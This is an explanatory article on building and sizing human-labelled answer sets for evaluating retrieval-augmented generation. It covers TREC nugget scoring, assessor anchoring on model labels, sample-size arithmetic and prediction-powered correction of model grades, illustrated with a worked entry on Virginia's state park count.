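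## What a human-labelled answer set should contain

Many test sets store only a question and an answer, which is too little for a question such as "How many state parks are there in Virginia?" The human answer in ASQA gives 38 parks for 2016, but the Virginia Department of Conservation and Recreation counted 44 after a new park opened in October 2025. If an entry gives only the number 38, a grader cannot tell whether "44" is a mistake or newer information, and a reviewer who doubts the entry has to research the question again.

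### Questions from real users

The questions should come from the people who use the system, in their own words, because generated questions tend to be longer, be more specific and cover different pages. For the 2024 RAG track at TREC, the organisers took questions from Bing's search logs shortly before the contest, which made it less likely that a model had already seen them. A company can do the same with its support requests, but should sample them at random, since people who pick questions by hand may favour those they already know how to answer.

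Real questions are not always available. For example, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*) wanted requests of two or three sentences but found no existing collection, so they used an automated process to merge related short queries into longer requests. People did much of the labelling, but the results may not carry over to requests that people would type themselves.

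Vague questions belong in the set because users ask them, but the assessor has to know what the person wanted. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which systems wrote reports from news articles in four languages. Each request included background on the person asking, for example that they were an archaeologist who needed a report on Machu Picchu for fieldwork. Eleven of the 50 problem statements appeared twice with different backgrounds, since a fact that one reader needs may be useless to another.

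Some questions should have no answer in the documents, because otherwise the test cannot show whether a system invents answers. For these questions, the stored answer should state what is missing. In *GACC-Bench* (2026), for example, one question is whether the source gives a 2020 census population for Galax, a city in Virginia, and the stored answer is that it does not. The assessor should also record their searches, because an "unanswerable" label is only as reliable as the search behind it.

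Other questions contain a false assumption. *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Is NVIDIA's pullback in July 2025 a buying opportunity?" The share price did not pull back that month, but three of four leading models accepted the premise and recommended buying. The stored answer should point out the false assumption, or a grader may give credit for advice that sounds sensible but relies on it.

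### Answers, passages and dates

People who know the subject should write or approve the answers. For *FinTradeBench*, a financial expert rated model-written answers to 150 questions on accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, then chose the best one and edited it if necessary. The expert did not know which model had written each answer, so a model's reputation could not affect the choice. However, the expert verified these references and did not write them from scratch, and an expert who starts from drafts may miss a point that all of them omit. Writing down the main points before reading the drafts would reduce that risk.

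Each answer also needs the passages that support it. A second person can then check the answer without repeating the search, and when a document changes, the team can find every answer that depends on it. The RAGTIME assessors highlighted useful passages as they read and translated the facts into English, so colleagues who could not read Arabic, Chinese or Russian could work with the facts too.

Some questions have several acceptable answers. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) gives the Virginia question as an example of an ambiguous question. Another of its examples is what Roy Orbison's first number one hit was, which depends on whether the person means the American or the British charts. The entry should list every acceptable answer and state whether a candidate must give one of them or all. In RAGTIME, any listed answer earned full credit. That rule suits the Orbison question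 but not a question about a drug's side effects, because a patient needs the whole list.

Each entry should give the date on which the answer was true, not the date it was entered. *GACC-Bench* dates each figure separately, giving Galax 7,042 inhabitants in the 2010 census and an estimated 6,941 in 2015. Agrawal and colleagues tie every question to a point in time and exclude later evidence. Otherwise a system could get credit for a correct figure that nobody knew at the time.

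### Independent labels and a record of their origin

At least two people should label each item without seeing each other's work. A single label cannot show that a question is ambiguous or a source unclear, and the frequent disagreement among crowd workers suggests that such cases are common. The team should decide before labelling starts how to settle disagreements, for example by discussion or by asking a third specialist. It should also keep the original labels, because a wrong answer to an item on which two specialists disagreed is a weak reason to fail a system.

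The set also needs a record of who or what wrote each item. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) includes such a record for a benchmark that rates code quality in 54 directories. Senior engineers scored 15 directories and settled disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a language model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and the model labelled the other 39.

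The paper discloses this and does not call the labels "expert human labels". Without the disclosure, readers would assume that a grader that agrees with the benchmark agrees with engineers, but another model labelled 72% of the directories. The figure of 0.3 comes from the engineers' 15 directories, which Wahi used to tune the model, so the model's error on the other 39 could be larger.

Lawrie and colleagues similarly disclosed that GPT-5 mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 labels they needed on whether a cited document supported a sentence. An error in distributing the work had left those pairs unlabelled. On 1,000 pairs that people had also labelled, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81.

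A human-labelled answer set has to record how each item was drafted and checked, because a description of the whole set can hide large differences between items. *FinTradeBench* has 1,400 questions, but experts fully reviewed only a core of 400. A person checked the larger set only for severe failures. A useful record gives the person or model version that drafted the item, the person who checked it, the date, and any model output the checker saw before checking.

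The record should also include any later changes to the human labels. In another of Wahi's test sets, human reviewers decided whether contract clauses broke the rules, but the program that loaded their decisions reversed some of them.

### How assessors make and score key facts

TREC has used key facts, or nuggets, to grade long answers since 2003. *The Great Nugget Recall* describes the manual version for the 2024 track:

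1. Assessors read the retrieved passages and pick out those that are at least related to the question.
2. One assessor uses them to write up to 20 key facts.
3. The assessor marks a fact as *vital* if a good answer must contain it, and as *okay* if it is useful but not essential.
4. The same assessor reads each system's answer and marks every fact as fully, partly or not at all present. The meaning has to match, but the wording does not.

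The main score uses only the vital facts, and a second score uses all of them:

vital score = vital facts fully present / all vital facts

overall score = facts fully present / all facts

A partly present fact counts as 0. A system's final score is its average over all questions.

One question in the 2024 track asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. GPT-4o wrote a list of facts and marked one system's answer. These are five facts from that list:

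| Key fact | Importance | Present in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more people | Vital | No |
| Rulers exchanged captives for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| The trade could not have grown so large without the rulers | Vital | Fully |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

On these five facts, the vital score is 2/4 = 0.5 and the overall score is 2/5 = 0.4. On five facts from a list that an assessor had edited, the same answer got a vital score of 1 and an overall score of 0.2, because it contained the only vital fact, that rulers sold slaves to European traders, and none of the four okay ones. So the choice of vital facts can change a score as much as the marking does.

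People also choose fewer facts. In a trial round of RAGTIME, language models turned the highlighted passages into an average of 146 key facts per request. In the main round, assessors wrote the facts themselves and averaged 16. The trial round limited reports to 2,000 characters, which is too short for 146 facts, so even a report with well-chosen content would have missed most of them.

### How well automatic scores track manual ones

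In the 2024 track, the fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.887 with human marking based on edited lists (36 questions) and 0.727 with human marking based on lists that people wrote from scratch (20 questions). With 20 questions, the first figure dropped to 0.826, so the number of questions explains part of the gap.

Agreement was much weaker within single questions. When the researchers ranked the 45 systems separately for each question, the average tau was 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the type of list and score. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs of systems in opposite order.

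Agreement improved when people decided which facts to list and GPT-4o only marked the answers. With edited lists, the average tau for the vital score within a question rose from 0.49 to 0.66. This division of work is also sensible because a team can reuse a list but must mark new answers after every change to the system, though editing a list took about an hour per question and writing one took two and a half hours.

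The 2025 track allows a similar comparison. Assessors edited model-written lists for 22 requests and marked the answers of 20 systems by hand. These are the vital scores of the four systems that they placed highest:

| System | Edited facts, people marked | Edited facts, GPT-4.1 marked | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
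| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Across all 20 systems, the published scores imply a tau of about 0.84 between human marking and GPT-4.1's marking of the same facts, and about 0.8 between human marking and the fully automatic version. Both figures are approximate because the scores are given to only two decimal places. Upadhyay and colleagues also found much more scatter within single requests than across systems. Their manual scores all rely on edited lists, so the 2025 results cannot show how the systems would have ranked on lists that people wrote from scratch.

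The systems' scores were less stable than their ranking. GPT-4.1's marking raised the vital scores of all 20 systems, by 0.09 on average. In 2024, GPT-4o had been stricter than human assessors, marking 27% of the edited facts as fully present in the answers, compared with the assessors' 36%. A team should therefore compare a sample of its model's marks with human marks before reporting a score.

### Checking whether a cited passage supports the answer

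A key-fact score measures which key facts an answer includes, not whether everything in the answer is true. An answer with every vital fact and three false sentences still gets a vital score of 1. The RAG tracks therefore also checked whether the cited passages supported the answers.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared human assessors with GPT-4o on the answers of 45 systems to 36 questions. For each sentence, both judged whether the first passage it cited gave full, partial or no support, which counted as 1, 0.5 or 0. Two scores follow from these values:

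weighted precision = sum of the values / number of citations judged

weighted recall = sum of the values / number of sentences

Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one with no citation. Precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5, so a missing citation lowers recall but not precision.

The assessors judged every sentence from scratch for 22 questions, and for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label and could correct it. The kappa values below were calculated from the published label counts, and the tau values come from a shorter version of the study, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025).

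| | From scratch | Correcting GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa with GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Kendall's tau between system rankings (precision) | 0.88 | 0.79 |

When assessors saw the label, agreement was higher on single sentences but lower on the ranking of systems. The lower ranking agreement (tau) may be due to the smaller number of questions, because a ranking based on 14 questions is less stable than one based on 22.

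Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. When the original assessor had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. When the assessor had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, the figures were 52% and 37%. The researchers conclude that a model can be a reliable alternative to human assessors for this task.

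That conclusion relies heavily on one person's view of what counts as support. This person chose "full support" for half of the sentences, while the original assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% of them. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o even more often, but the two models may share a tendency, and both chose "partial support" for about half of the sentences.

The examples show that people make avoidable mistakes. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both ages, but the assessor chose "no support". Assessors sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and may sometimes have relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different errors, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or overlooking the end of a sentence.

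### Does seeing the model's label sway the assessor?

The rise from 56% to 72% is consistent with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But the two groups of questions were different, and the second may have been easier. A visible label can also help by prompting an assessor to look again for evidence. The second check cannot separate these explanations because it covered only disagreements, so it left out any sentence where an assessor wrongly accepted GPT-4o's label.

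Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) tested anchoring more directly by giving different groups of crowd workers the same 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19. The workers chose which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of five workers chose it. One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups each saw GPT-4's suggestions in a different form, either as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or as highlighted options.

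Without suggestions, the workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. In the groups that saw suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, so telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. Workers who saw suggestions were not faster, but they felt more confident. The number of excerpts for one theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its text suggestions, even though its own labels were the same in both cases. A model's score in a RAG test can be inflated in the same way if people approve reference answers written by the model and the team then tests that model against them.

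The effect of seeing a model's labels is probably smaller when specialists check whether a passage contains a date or an amount. That task is less subjective than choosing themes, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts may be less susceptible than crowd workers. Even so, high agreement between a model and people who have seen its labels is not independent evidence of the model's quality.

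One remedy is to show annotators the model's label only after they have made their own first judgment, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' characteristics from what they say. This preserves an independent label and still lets annotators use the model's label to find omissions. For example, the model labelled the Italian remark "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") as suggesting that the speaker is vegetarian, which the annotators had missed.

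A team that cannot do two labelling passes can hide the model's label for a random share of the items. If people agree with the model much more often when they can see its label, the label is influencing them, but this difference alone does not show whether it makes their labels better or worse.

### The Virginia question as a complete entry

The first step is to decide what to count. The Virginia Department of Conservation and Recreation's *fun facts* page mentions land still under development, such as Mayo River, so "state parks" could mean all parks or only those open to visitors. A visitor probably wants the number of open parks, so the entry should specify that.

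Official sources disagree even about that number. One copy of the Virginia Department of Conservation and Recreation's *History of Virginia State Parks* gives 43 open parks, and another gives 44. The lower figure may be older, but neither copy has a date that would settle this.

*Attendance continues to increase as more people travel to Virginia State Parks* (Wells, 2024), a post for the state agency, calls Sweet Run, which opened in 2023, the 44th park. The agency later gave the same number to Hayfields, which opened on October 20, 2025. Either the agency changed how it counts parks or one of the numbers is wrong. The Hayfields announcement is the better source for the current number because it is more recent and gives a total for the whole system.

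The entry then has one vital fact and three okay ones:

| Key fact | Importance | True on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia has 44 open state parks | Vital | From October 20, 2025 | Agency announcement on Hayfields |
| Hayfields is the newest park | Okay | From October 20, 2025 | Same announcement |
| The system opened with six parks | Okay | June 15, 1936 | *History of Virginia State Parks* |
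| The system had 37 parks | Okay | November 2, 2016 | Agency blog post |

The last fact conflicts with the figure of 38 for 2016 in ASQA. The Virginia Department of Conservation and Recreation gave 37 in a post about that year's visitor numbers. Two people should check all four facts independently, and the record should list the 2016 figure as disputed until they settle it.

Suppose two systems answer the question in December 2026:

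- Candidate A: "Virginia had 38 state parks in 2016, up from six in 1936."
- Candidate B: "Virginia has 44 state parks. The newest, Hayfields, opened in October 2025."

| Key fact | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 44 open parks | No | Yes |
| Hayfields is the newest | No | Yes |
| Six parks in 1936 | Yes | No |
| 37 parks in 2016 | No | No |
| Vital score | 0/1 = 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Overall score | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

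A grader that followed ASQA's human answer would accept A and probably reject B. With the dated facts, B has the higher overall and vital scores. If the reviewers decide that 38 was the right number for 2016, A's overall score rises to 0.5 and ties with B's, but B still has the higher vital score.

The result also depends on the date of the question. If the test uses a fixed copy of documents from November 2016, the number for 2016 becomes the vital fact, and "44" is wrong.

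A third system could answer "38, 43 or 44" and get a full vital score, because the formula does not penalise wrong alternatives. The entry therefore also needs a rule that a candidate gets no credit for the vital fact if it gives several current totals without choosing one. When Virginia opens another park, the team adds an end date to the first two facts and writes new ones for the updated total and the newest park.

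## How many human labels are needed

A person needs a long time to make an entry as careful as the one on Virginia's parks, so a team will want to make only as many as it needs. That number depends mainly on how small a difference the team wants to detect.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Suppose systems A and B answer the same n questions. For each question, let d be 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is A's score minus B's.

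If systems A and B differ on 20% of questions and A's true accuracy is 5 percentage points higher, only A is right on 12.5% of questions and only B is right on 7.5%.

1. The variance of d is the average of d² minus the square of the average of d, or 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975.
2. With 100 questions, the standard error of the gap is √(0.1975 / 100) = 0.0444.
3. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 1.96 × 0.0444 = 0.087, or about 8.7 points.

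Even if the test showed exactly the true gap, the interval would run from −3.7 to 13.7 points, so the team could not tell which system was better.

To detect the gap reliably, the test needs a smaller standard error. A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of tests to get that far, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Solving for n gives

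n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1975 / 0.05² ≈ 620

The same calculation for other cases gives these numbers of questions:

| Share of questions on which the systems differ | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 620 | 150 |
| 30% | 5,880 | 930 | 230 |

Testing both systems on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If A scores 80% and B 75% on separate sets, each system needs about 1,090 questions to detect the difference reliably. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of the formula and concludes from a similar example, with a 3-point gap, that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Many RAG test sets have about 100. At that size, if the two systems' results differ on 20% of questions, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 12 points.

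These figures assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the same passage are not, because a system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, so DROP was about as informative as a test with a ninth as many independent questions. A generator that writes five questions per document creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

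Running the same questions several times is a poor substitute for more questions. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two ways of searching and spent about 34 million model tokens on each of three test designs:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

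The design with the most questions was the most precise, but the questions came from public sets that already had reference answers. A team that has to pay people to write each new reference would spend more on that design than the cost of its tokens.

### Correcting many model grades with a few human ones

A model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its errors don't cancel out. Prediction-powered inference estimates the average error on a small sample that people have also graded, then subtracts it. If the model alone grades N answers, and both the model and people grade n others, the estimate is

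corrected score = average model grade on the N answers + average of (human grade − model grade) on the n answers

Suppose the grader passes 82% of 5,000 answers. People check another 300, drawn at random from the same system's answers, with this result:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 219 | 27 |
| Grader: incorrect | 9 | 45 |

The grader passed 246 of the 300 answers and the people passed 228, so the grader overstates the score by 18 answers, or 6 percentage points. The corrected score is 82 − 6 = 76%.

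The variance has one part for each sample:

variance = Var(model grade) / N + Var(human grade − model grade) / n

The first part is 0.82 × 0.18 / 5,000 = 0.00003. For the second, the grades differ on 36 of the 300 answers (12%), with an average difference of −0.06. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.1164, and dividing by 300 gives 0.00039. The two parts add up to 0.00042, so the standard error is √0.00042 ≈ 0.0204 and the 95% interval is 76% plus or minus 4.0 points.

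The uncorrected score of 82% would have been wrong despite its margin of only 1.1 points. The 300 human labels alone would have given 76% with a margin of 4.8 points, so the 5,000 model grades help only a little. They help because they can be used to check whether the human-checked sample was typical. If the 300 answers had been slightly easier, with the grader passing 84% of them and people passing 78%, the human labels alone would have given 78%, but the corrected score would still have been 76%.

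A refined version, called PPI++, gives the model grades less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.68, and the margin shrinks to 3.7 points. That is the margin the team would have got from 500 human labels without a grader. The general rule is

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

where ρ is the correlation between human and model grades. Here ρ² is 0.42. Even an unlimited number of model grades would only make the 300 labels worth about 520.

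*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this approach with an older one that treats the grader as a faulty measuring instrument. The older approach estimates how often the grader passes right answers (219/228 = 96% here) and rejects wrong ones (45/72 = 62.5%), then uses those rates to correct the 82% pass rate, which also gives 76% in this example.

To compare two systems, a team applies the correction to d, the difference between their grades on a question, instead of to single grades. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the saving depends on the squared correlation between the grader's d and the human d. If it is 0.4 and the grader scores 5,000 further questions, the number of questions that people must label falls from 620 to about 390. The correlation for differences can be much higher or lower than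 for single grades, so a team should measure it in a pilot.

### What the correction assumes

*ARES* uses prediction-powered inference for RAG. In tests with 25 to 400 human labels, it needed at least 150. On real RAG systems, its 95% confidence intervals were on average 7.4 points wide for passage relevance and 6.1 points wide for answer relevance.

*ARES* also reports needing 78% fewer labels than ordinary human grading. That figure compares one set of 300 labels with 150 labels for each of nine artificial systems, or 1,350 in all. Most of the reduction therefore comes from using the same labels to correct every system's score, which works only if the grader's average error is the same for all of them. A grader with self-preference has a larger average error on some systems than on others. If it overrates one system by 6 points and another by 1, a shared correction leaves the 5-point advantage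 in place.

The labels must also come from a random sample, and the team must not have used them to improve the grader. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that adjusting a grader's prompt after looking at the labelled answers makes its error look smaller than it is. *ARES* breaks this rule slightly by using the labelled set to decide when to stop training its graders. The effect was probably small, since the intervals from *ARES* contained the true value more than 95% of the time in the test on real systems.

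For RAG, what people check the answers against matters just as much. If they use the documents, the correction also removes the average effect of wrong references. If they use the same stored references as the grader, it removes only the grader's mistakes. It can't fix unrealistic questions in either case.

### How few labels are enough?

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system and treats 15 as the minimum. Thirty is much lower than the 150 in *ARES*, and it is enough for the statistics to work properly but not for a precise answer. In the example above, 30 labels would leave a margin of about 12 points. Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that with very few labels, the correction in PPI++ can make the result less accurate than using the human labels alone, because PPI++ has to estimate the weight from those same labels.

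In Arawjo's simulations, a grader was worth using once ρ² reached about 0.4, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 for right-or-wrong grades. A grader with a ρ² below 0.2 added almost nothing. The grader in the example is just above the 0.4 threshold, with a ρ² of 0.42 and a kappa of 0.64.

The correction is still needed when kappa is high. In one simulation with a kappa of 0.81, a standard test on the uncorrected grades found a difference between equally good conditions about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With marks on a scale, the risk of this error was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often describe as almost perfect. A grader can agree closely with people and still slightly favour one system, and in a large test that preference will look like a real difference.

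### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no statistical refinement lets a grader replace most of the human labels if the grader is no more accurate than the system it grades.

Let b be the share of the system's answers that are right, and a the share on which the grader's verdict is right. If a is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased correction can make an estimate from n human labels more precise than one from 2n human labels alone. This limit holds however many answers the grader marks. The theorem assumes right-or-wrong grades, a random sample for labelling, and a method that uses only the grades and not the content of the questions.

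The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method of this kind beats the weighted correction described above, which makes each label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels. It remains to show that a weak grader leaves at least half of the variance in the human grades unexplained:

1. Replace each verdict with the probability r that the answer is right, given that verdict. In the table above, r is 219/246 = 89% after a pass and 9/54 = 17% after a fail.
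2. The variance that a verdict leaves unexplained is r(1 − r). The probability it gives to the wrong outcome is, on average, 2r(1 − r), exactly twice as much.
3. If the grader is no more accurate than the system, that average probability is at least 1 − b over all answers. The unexplained variance is therefore at least (1 − b) / 2.
4. The total variance of the human grades is b(1 − b). The unexplained share is at least 1 / (2b), and since b cannot exceed 1, this is at least half.

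Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a grader with 90% accuracy marks all 100. Even if the grader rejects all ten wrong answers, its ten mistakes mean that it also rejects ten right ones. Only half of the 20 rejected answers are wrong, and there is no way to tell which half from the grades alone. In this case, each human label combined with the grades is worth 1.8 human labels used alone.

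The savings in practice were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested graders on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. The factor stayed below two except when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU it was often well below two. They also report that in earlier studies the gain in effective labels rarely exceeded 50%. If the system correctly answers every yes-or-no question that the grader can, and some others, the factor is at most 1.125.

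High agreement does not guarantee a saving either, because it can arise by chance when most answers are right.

### When the grader has a correct reference

On MMLU, the graders had to work out the answers themselves, so grading was as hard as answering. A correct reference makes grading much easier, and the factor-of-two limit no longer applies. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if the grader makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the system, with ε no greater than 1, the factor is at most 2/ε.

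In the earlier example, the system was wrong on 24% of answers and the grader on 12%, so ε is 0.5 and the limit is 4. The actual factor was only 1.7. If a reference reduced the grader's errors to 6%, split evenly between wrong passes and wrong rejections, the limit would rise to 8 and the actual factor to 3.3. The team would then need about 30% of the original number of human labels.

Experiments by Krumdick and colleagues give a rough idea of whether this is realistic. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa was 0.13 with its own references and 0.81 with human ones. Cohen's kappa equals the correlation between two graders when both pass the same share of answers. If that holds here, the two kappas correspond to factors of about 1.02 and 2.9. On hard questions, a model that writes its own references would therefore save almost no human labels, while correct references could save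 about two thirds.

To get the full benefit on 5,000 questions, a team needs 5,000 references that are mostly correct, and having people verify them all could take far more time than the grader saves. Using generated references makes most sense where they are already accurate, as they often are for simple questions about a single passage.

### Choosing which part of the system to label

A wrong answer may come from a failed search or from a model that misused good passages. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, describe a Bayesian model that separates these. It has three yes-or-no variables: whether the search found everything needed (R), whether the system declined to answer (A), and whether the answer was right (T). Their joint probability follows the order in which a RAG system works:

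P(R, A, T) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(T | A, R)

A generator behaves correctly if it declines after a failed search or answers correctly after a successful one. How often it does this can matter more than its score. On Natural Questions with an embedding-based search, three generators gave right answers to 23.9%, 24.2% and 24.3% of questions, but behaved correctly on 16.4%, 41.4% and 49.6%. The 16.4% is for Apertus 8B, which hardly ever declined.

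The model can also use items with only some of the labels, so the researchers started with 100 fully labelled questions and tested which extra labels help most. Search labels were more useful than answer labels for estimating how often the generator behaves correctly. A program can detect whether the system declined, and in three of the four possible cases, that and the search label R are enough to determine whether the generator behaved correctly. A person needs to check the answer as well only when the search succeeded and the system answered. Search labels helped very little in estimating the share of right answers. Labelling both was a safe choice for either purpose. A team can also reuse search labels for every generator that receives the same passages.

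Von Däniken and colleagues then added 5,000 grades by GPT-4o mini to 200 fully labelled questions. The interval for the share of right answers narrowed from 12.5 to 11.5 points, and the interval for correct behaviour narrowed from 9.4 to 8.0. GPT-4o mini passed 88% of right answers but also 43% of wrong ones. With about 30% of answers right, these rates imply a ρ² of about 0.17, which is below Arawjo's cut-off. The researchers call the improvements marginal, which fits the first interval better than the second. Narrowing the second interval as much with human labels alone would have taken roughly 75 more questions, although adding the model's grades hardly changed the average error of the estimate.

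### A budget for 620 questions

The table applies published rates to the 620 questions from the first example. The times for experts and assessors come from *OpenScholar* and *The Great Nugget Recall*. The writing costs for freelancers and GPT-4o come from the crowdsourcing study by Gienapp and colleagues. The $50 hourly wage for experts and assessors is an assumption.

| Task | Rate per question | Hours | Cost |
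|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes an answer | 2.5 cents | – | $16 |
| A freelancer writes an answer | $2.89 | about 105 | $1,800 |
| An expert writes an answer | 56 minutes | 579 | $28,900 |
| An assessor edits a model's list of key facts | 1 hour | 620 | $31,000 |
| An assessor writes the list from scratch | 2.5 hours | 1,550 | $77,500 |
| An expert compares two systems' answers | 5 minutes | 52 | $2,600 |

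For a single decision between two systems, asking experts to judge answers is by far the cheapest way to use them. Gienapp and colleagues also recommend having people compare two answers because it is cost-effective. Adding a model as a grader can reduce the cost further. With a squared correlation of 0.4, experts need to compare the answers to 390 questions, for about $1,600. With 0.17, they need 525 questions, for about $2,200, and the model's fees may use up much of the saving.

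Edited lists of key facts can be reused, unlike judgments. But 620 lists cost as much as twelve full rounds of judging, so they pay off only for a team that tests often. A team could instead edit 100 lists for $5,000, use them to catch large drops in quality after each change, and have experts judge 390 pairs whenever a decision is close. With four close decisions a year, this plan costs about $11,500 in the first year.

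The five-minute rate makes judging look less expensive because the *OpenScholar* experts did not have to verify the facts. If checking both answers against the documents takes 15 minutes, a full round of 620 judgments costs $7,750, and the edited lists cost as much as four rounds instead of twelve.
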